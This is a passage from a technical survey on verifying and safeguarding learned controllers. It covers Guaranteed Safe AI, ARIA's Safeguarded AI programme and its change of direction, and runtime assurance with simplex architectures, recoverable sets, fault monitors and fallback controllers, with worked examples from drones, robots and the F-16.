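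Verifying over a set of models can let a controller safely learn which model is correct. In the dual control example, the sign of the gain is unknown, so an input *u* changes the output from 1 to either 1 + *u* or 1 − *u*. If an output above 1.2 counts as failure, a verifier that considers both cases approves inputs of up to 0.2 in either direction. The controller can then apply 0.1, learn the sign from the output and submit a larger input for approval.

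Ydstie wanted adaptive controllers to be able to stabilize every model in their set. A Guaranteed Safe AI system would similarly have to prove, before acting, that it could stay safe under every world model in its set.

Guaranteed Safe AI no longer has to assume stable zeros, because a verifier can check directly that the inputs stay bounded, provided that the world model describes the inputs correctly and the specification includes them.

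The premises about order, delay and disturbances are harder to replace. If a designer knows roughly how large the omitted effects are, a sound overapproximation can include them, as the robust adaptive theorems did. Without that knowledge, the designer has to guess their size, and the verifier cannot detect a guess that is too low. In this respect, Guaranteed Safe AI is closer to the robust theorems than to the ones Rohrs and his colleagues criticized.

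Another difference from adaptive control is that the model stays fixed during use. Rohrs's plant would have stayed stable if the designer had frozen the gains. If developers freeze both the world model and the policy, the slow drift and bursting seen in adaptive control cannot occur. The remaining danger is that the model was wrong from the start or has gone out of date.

However, some versions of the proposal include learning during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues mention further training of the world model at run time, and the household robot in their example learns continuously. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act while building a simpler symbolic version for the verifier to analyze. The agent's behaviour would then affect the data used to update the model, as in adaptive control.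 Verifying the policy again after each update would ensure that it is safe according to the latest model, but would not show that this model is more accurate than the previous one.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put these ideas into practice with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. The programme originally aimed to show that a "gatekeeper", which verifies an AI system's outputs before they take effect, could make powerful AI safe and useful in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that its theory teams were to develop languages for sound overapproximations of many kinds of system. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that, by April 2025, nine other teams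 were working on quantitative guarantees for applications.

In November 2025 the programme changed direction because general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had planned to spend £18 million on a team that would develop specialized machine learning for the gatekeeper, but he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

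ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. It had intended these applications partly to show a safer way to deploy AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The plan starts with cybersecurity and leaves physical systems until the tools mature. Those systems would combine a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup. Certified autonomy is not the goal for scientific models of climate, epidemics or the economy, and Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness.

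ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Progress in this area has been fast. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and its proof, the success rate was 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

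Verified software is valuable for AI safety because it could make computer systems much harder to attack, but it is only a weak test of whether a world model can be accurate enough. A programming language has exact rules, so a model of a program can be nearly perfect, unlike a model of a pedestrian. ARIA gave other reasons for the change, so its decision is not evidence that accurate world models are impossible, but the programme has postponed the hardest part of the original proposal. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. She also lists as an open problem how to show an outside party that a proof describes the system in front of them.

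In November 2026, ARIA's description of the programme did not mention a verified system that controls physical equipment through a learned model. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. The team was working with industrial partners to test AI tools.

Other researchers verify learned controllers, but only against a model of the plant. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) looks for sets of states that a system with a neural network controller provably never leaves once inside. The proof applies to a discrete-time version of the plant's equations. Developers typically train such controllers on the same kind of model, because training takes millions of trials and a partly trained controller could cause accidents on the real plant. An error in the equations can therefore undermine both the training and the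 proof.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a way to remove prediction error within a stated set of rules. Someone declares the rules of an environment symbolically, and the system accepts a program as its world model only if the program reproduces those rules exactly. The agent can then plan with the same program that runs the environment, so errors do not build up over a long plan. According to the paper, the model can still differ from reality, but any remaining errors are in the specification and in perception. A robot, for example, would still have to work out from its cameras which state it was in.

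## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A wrong model may go unnoticed until the system built on it fails. Engineers therefore often add a runtime monitor, which compares predictions with measurements during operation and hands control to a simpler controller when the two disagree. Rohrs and colleagues called for this kind of "safety net" in 1985. Guaranteed Safe AI includes similar checks, and Ammann lists them as an extra layer of defence in ARIA's plan. A backup helps only if it takes over while it can still save the system, so engineers have to work out when it must do so.

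### The simplex architecture

The standard design is called the simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be an unverified neural network, normally runs the plant. A fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to analyze stands by, and a decision module chooses between the two at every control step. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) says that with this design, engineers can change the advanced controller without repeating the safety verification.

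The decision module cannot wait until the system breaks a safety limit. Like the cart rolling toward the edge of the table, a system can be within its limits and already beyond saving. The module therefore uses a smaller set of states, called the recoverable set, from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. At each step it does the following:

1. It measures the plant's state.
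2. It predicts the next state if the plant receives the advanced controller's command.
3. If that state is in the recoverable set, it passes the command on.
4. If not, it connects the fallback.
5. It returns control once the fallback has stabilized the plant.

Suppose the plant d*x*/d*t* = *θx* + *u* has *θ* = 2 and an actuator that limits *u* to between −1 and 1. Even at full effort, the fallback can shrink a deviation only if 2|*x*| is less than 1, so the recoverable set is every *x* between −0.5 and 0.5. At the edge of this set, an advanced controller pushing the wrong way would move *x* outward at a rate of 2, or by 0.1 in a control step of 0.05 seconds. A common rule, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), shrinks the set by the furthest the state can move in one step, so here the fallback takes over when |*x*| reaches 0.4.

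Returning control to the advanced controller also needs care, because switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the fallback in control for a minimum "dwell time". The Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, an operating-system fault that crashes the fallback or the decision module leaves the plant unprotected.

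### The model behind the recoverable set

The boundary at 0.5 came from a model. If *θ* is really 3, the recoverable set ends at 0.33, and a fallback that takes over at 0.4 cannot stop the deviation from growing. Setting the boundary from the learner's current estimate of *θ* would make the fallback depend on the same estimate whose errors it is supposed to guard against. If the designer knows only that *θ* is at most 4, a boundary of 0.25 is safe for every value up to that limit. After the allowance for one control step, the advanced controller may then operate only at deviations up to 0.15.

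Still, this model has less to predict than a general world model, because it describes the plant under one fixed controller. Engineers can test that controller on the real plant before deployment, starting from states near the edge of the set. The model should err towards predicting the worst behaviour the plant could show, and the learner should not be able to change the model. Hobbs and colleagues add that predictions tend to be less accurate for longer recoveries, which favours a fallback that reaches safety quickly.

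Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how misleading such a model can be. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They computed the recoverable set from simple equations of motion and then repeatedly reversed the advanced controller's steering. In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 0.98 metres of its path. They then ran tests in a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the real robot.

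| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, realistic simulator (circular path) | Largest deviation, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The researchers found by experiment that the real robot needed 15 times the look-ahead that was enough under the model. They later let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot along an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. This result is encouraging, but it comes from three runs, with a look-ahead between one that had failed and one that had worked.

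*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a runtime assurance system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The system simulates a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, and blends the pilot's commands with that maneuver as the aircraft nears the edge of the set of states from which it can recover. Its model treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system passed all 14 tests.

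However, the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The model represents the aircraft's response as a first-order lag, which cannot overshoot, so limiting the command to between 0.2 and 4 g should have been enough. Singletary and colleagues attribute the excess to the actuators. An engineer could allow for an error of that size with a small margin.

A neural network can also learn which states are recoverable. *RAYA* (2026) reports tests of this on a small drone flying in the airflow of two fans, with either altered aerodynamics or a motor losing power. The drone completed all five flights in each condition, though it touched the floor once, and it completed none with the comparison controllers. However, five successes in five flights are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

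### When the residual stays silent

A decision module that checks only the plant's state doesn't react until the state nears the boundary. A residual monitor could react sooner, because the model's errors may begin while the plant is still far from danger. But in Anderson's bursting example, the residual is zero as long as the output is steady, even when the estimates are badly wrong.

It becomes nonzero only when something disturbs the output. Suppose both estimates equal *p* and the output is off by a small amount *z*. The model always predicts that *z* will change at the rate −2*z*, because the controller was designed to achieve that. The real rate is −2*z*/*p*, so the residual is

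2(1 − 1/*p*)*z*.

At *p* = −0.1 this is 22*z*, which is a strong signal if *z* is large enough to measure. But the real pole is then at +20, so a deviation grows by a factor of about 22,000 in half a second. A deviation of one millionth, which few sensors could detect, reaches 0.02 in that time.

While *p* is still 0.1 and the loop is stable, the same formula gives a residual of −18*z*. Nudging the output by 0.01 would produce a residual of magnitude 0.18 and reveal the error before the instability begins. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (2021) uses this idea, adding a small perturbation at steady state to make faults easier to detect. Like other kinds of excitation, this makes the output less steady.

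Some methods guarantee that they will detect a fault within a set time. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) proves such a limit for faults that the designer has described in advance, provided that data from the faulty system stop fitting the normal model within a known number of samples. The bursting example has no such number, because constant signals fit both models forever.

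A monitor can also watch for a loss of stability without using a model. As many systems approach instability, they take longer to settle after each small disturbance, so successive measurements become more alike. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in the rotor speeds of a drone with damaged propellers over 247 flights. The drone reliably went out of control at around 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. At 10% it still flew normally, but successive readings had already become more alike.

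The increase was modest. A value from a drone with 10% damage exceeded one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. At 15% damage the figure was 76%. A single reading is therefore weak evidence, and van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that an operator cannot tell from the signal how close the drone is to losing control. In Anderson's example the signal would decrease instead, because the loop settles faster as the estimates fall from 1 to 0.1, making successive readings less alike. A monitor would therefore have to treat a change in either direction as a warning.

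### How much delay the fallback can tolerate

Suppose deviations in the real loop grow at the rate *λ*, so that they multiply by *e^(λt)* in time *t*. Let *zₐ* be the deviation that triggers the alarm and *zᵣ* the largest deviation from which the fallback can recover. If the fallback takes effect a time *τ* after the deviation passes *zₐ*, the deviation has by then reached *zₐe^(λτ)*. This must not exceed *zᵣ*, so

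*τ* ≤ ln(*zᵣ*/*zₐ*)/*λ*.

*An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) derives a deadline in the same way, by finding how long a faulty vehicle's state can grow before it passes a set limit. The table gives the longest tolerable delay for different growth rates.

| Growth rate *λ* | *zᵣ* is 10 times *zₐ* | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 4.6 s | 9.2 s | 13.8 s |
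| 2 per second | 1.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.5 s |
| 20 per second | 0.12 s | 0.23 s | 0.35 s |

At a growth rate *λ* of 20 per second, making the alarm ten times as sensitive gains only 0.12 seconds. Halving *λ* helps much more because it doubles the time available.

The designer cannot take *λ* from the learned model, because in the bursting example that model predicts that deviations shrink. Limiting the controller's gain can bound *λ* instead. With *b* and *c* both equal to 1, the growth rate in Anderson's plant is −*k* − 1, where *k* is the feedback gain. If the designer keeps *k* between −5 and 5, the rate cannot exceed 4, which leaves 1.2 seconds when *zᵣ* is 100 times *zₐ*. The bound still depends on the real *b* and *c*, but rough upper limits on them are enough.

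Monitors that process images can easily use up this time. The one in *RoboMonitor* (2026) takes 180 to 200 milliseconds for each set of observations. That was fast enough for a robot packing reels, where a mistake usually doesn't grow. But in a control loop with a pole at +20, a deviation grows about 55-fold in 200 milliseconds.

### False alarms and late alarms

Lowering the threshold *zₐ* gives earlier alarms, but ordinary noise then triggers more false ones. Suppose a monitor takes 100 readings a second and the noise is independent and normally distributed. A threshold of three standard deviations causes a false alarm about every 4 seconds, and a threshold of five causes one about every 5 hours. Raising the threshold from three to five delays detection by ln(5/3)/*λ*, which is 1 second at a growth rate of 0.5 per second and 0.03 seconds at 20, so a high threshold adds little delay when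 failures grow fast. Real residuals are harder to handle because small, harmless errors in the model can last for minutes and look like the start of a failure.

Pilots will switch off a system that interrupts them without reason. This was a central concern for the designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, rolls its wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Avoiding harm and interference therefore ranked above preventing collisions in the requirements. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic pull-up would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

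Auto GCAS has one of the best safety records of any runtime assurance system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Conditions are favourable because engineers know the aircraft well, the fallback is a single maneuver and the ground is stationary.

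Monitoring learned robot policies is harder because the monitor must detect many kinds of failure from images or from a network's internal signals. *RoboMonitor* and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) both include tests on real robots.

| Test | Failures detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboMonitor*, packing reels | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials | Up to 0.2 s of computing per set of observations |
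| *Sparse Internal Features*, stove task | 8 of 11 | 1 in 8 successful runs | Median of 2 s before the operator stopped the run |

In the packing test, 13 of the 15 attempted recoveries succeeded, and the system detected and fixed 72% of all failures. That is useful on a packing line but far from the standard for commercial aircraft, for which Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

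A robot can't always recover from a failure that its monitor detects. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated robots from earlier moments in their attempts more than 128,000 times. They called a moment recoverable if they could be reasonably confident that at least half of the new attempts from it would succeed. Of one policy's 66 failures, only 14 had a recoverable moment if the robot simply carried on. Adding a scripted move, in which the robot let go and backed away, raised this to 34. In the other 32, no alarm would have come early enough for either response to be reliable. With some other policies, the scripted move made recovery less likely.

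The robot can also stop and start again when the monitor raises an alarm, but this is worthwhile only if false alarms are rare. Suppose one attempt in eight fails, and stopping it immediately saves a fifth as much as an unnecessary restart wastes. There are seven successes for each failure, so the savings and waste balance when false alarms interrupt 0.2/7, or about 3%, of successful attempts. Using values from their tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a detector that caught every failure instantly would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A monitor tuned for a 5% rate made the robots less efficient than having no monitor.

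That limit applies to tasks where failure only wastes time. If each failure also caused equipment damage as bad as five unnecessary restarts, and the alarm came early enough to prevent the damage, then by the same calculation the limit would be false alarms on about 70% of successes.

Researchers can also overestimate how well a monitor predicts failure. Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a result from *RESCUE* in which a step counter got a perfect score for telling failures from successes. When the researchers controlled for elapsed time, the score of a monitor that tracked the robot's progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance.

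Combining monitors catches more kinds of failure but can add false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a detector for erratic movement with one for lack of progress. If two such detectors each gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the pair could give them in up to 10%. According to the same work, some failures may fit neither category.

### Tasks without a safe place to stop

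A delivery robot can usually stop as a fallback, but an aeroplane in flight can't. Hobbs and colleagues suggest fallbacks that keep moving safely, such as circling for an aeroplane or a collision-free orbit for a spacecraft. These take more planning than stopping, because the aeroplane needs enough room to circle and will eventually run out of fuel.

Doing nothing is a safe fallback only for some machines. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a small satellite whose learned controller turned it by changing the speed of internal wheels. If the satellite exceeded its limits, a separate monitor would stop sending commands and let it drift. This was acceptable because the satellite could generate enough power even while tumbling. The monitor never had to intervene during the reported flights, so those flights did not test the fallback. A robot arm holding or pressing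 against something might cause damage if it stopped, so it may have to keep holding or back away under control.

A helicopter is unstable in flight, so a backup computer has to be ready to take over almost immediately. *Mars Sample Recovery Helicopter Aerial Mode Commander Design Using Executable Models* (2026) describes two flight computers that run in parallel, with only one in command. If that one fails, the other takes over within a few control cycles, using stored information about the helicopter's mode and motion. This protects against a broken computer, but not against an error in a model that both computers use.

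When engineers cannot verify a fallback in advance, they can check its plans during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) proves this approach safe and tests it in simulation. The system accepts a command only if the fallback has a plan that would keep the plant safe afterwards. Otherwise it carries out the last plan that passed. With these checks, neural networks that sometimes produced unsafe commands kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding. The checks use a model to predict where each plan leads, so on a real aircraft an error in that model could make both an unsafe command and an unsafe fallback plan look safe.

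A system can fail its mission even when its fallback controller works. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated cars that received faulty high-level commands, such as a wrong target lane or speed. Monitoring immediate safety was not enough to keep the cars on their missions, so the framework also checks each command against the mission before the car acts on it.
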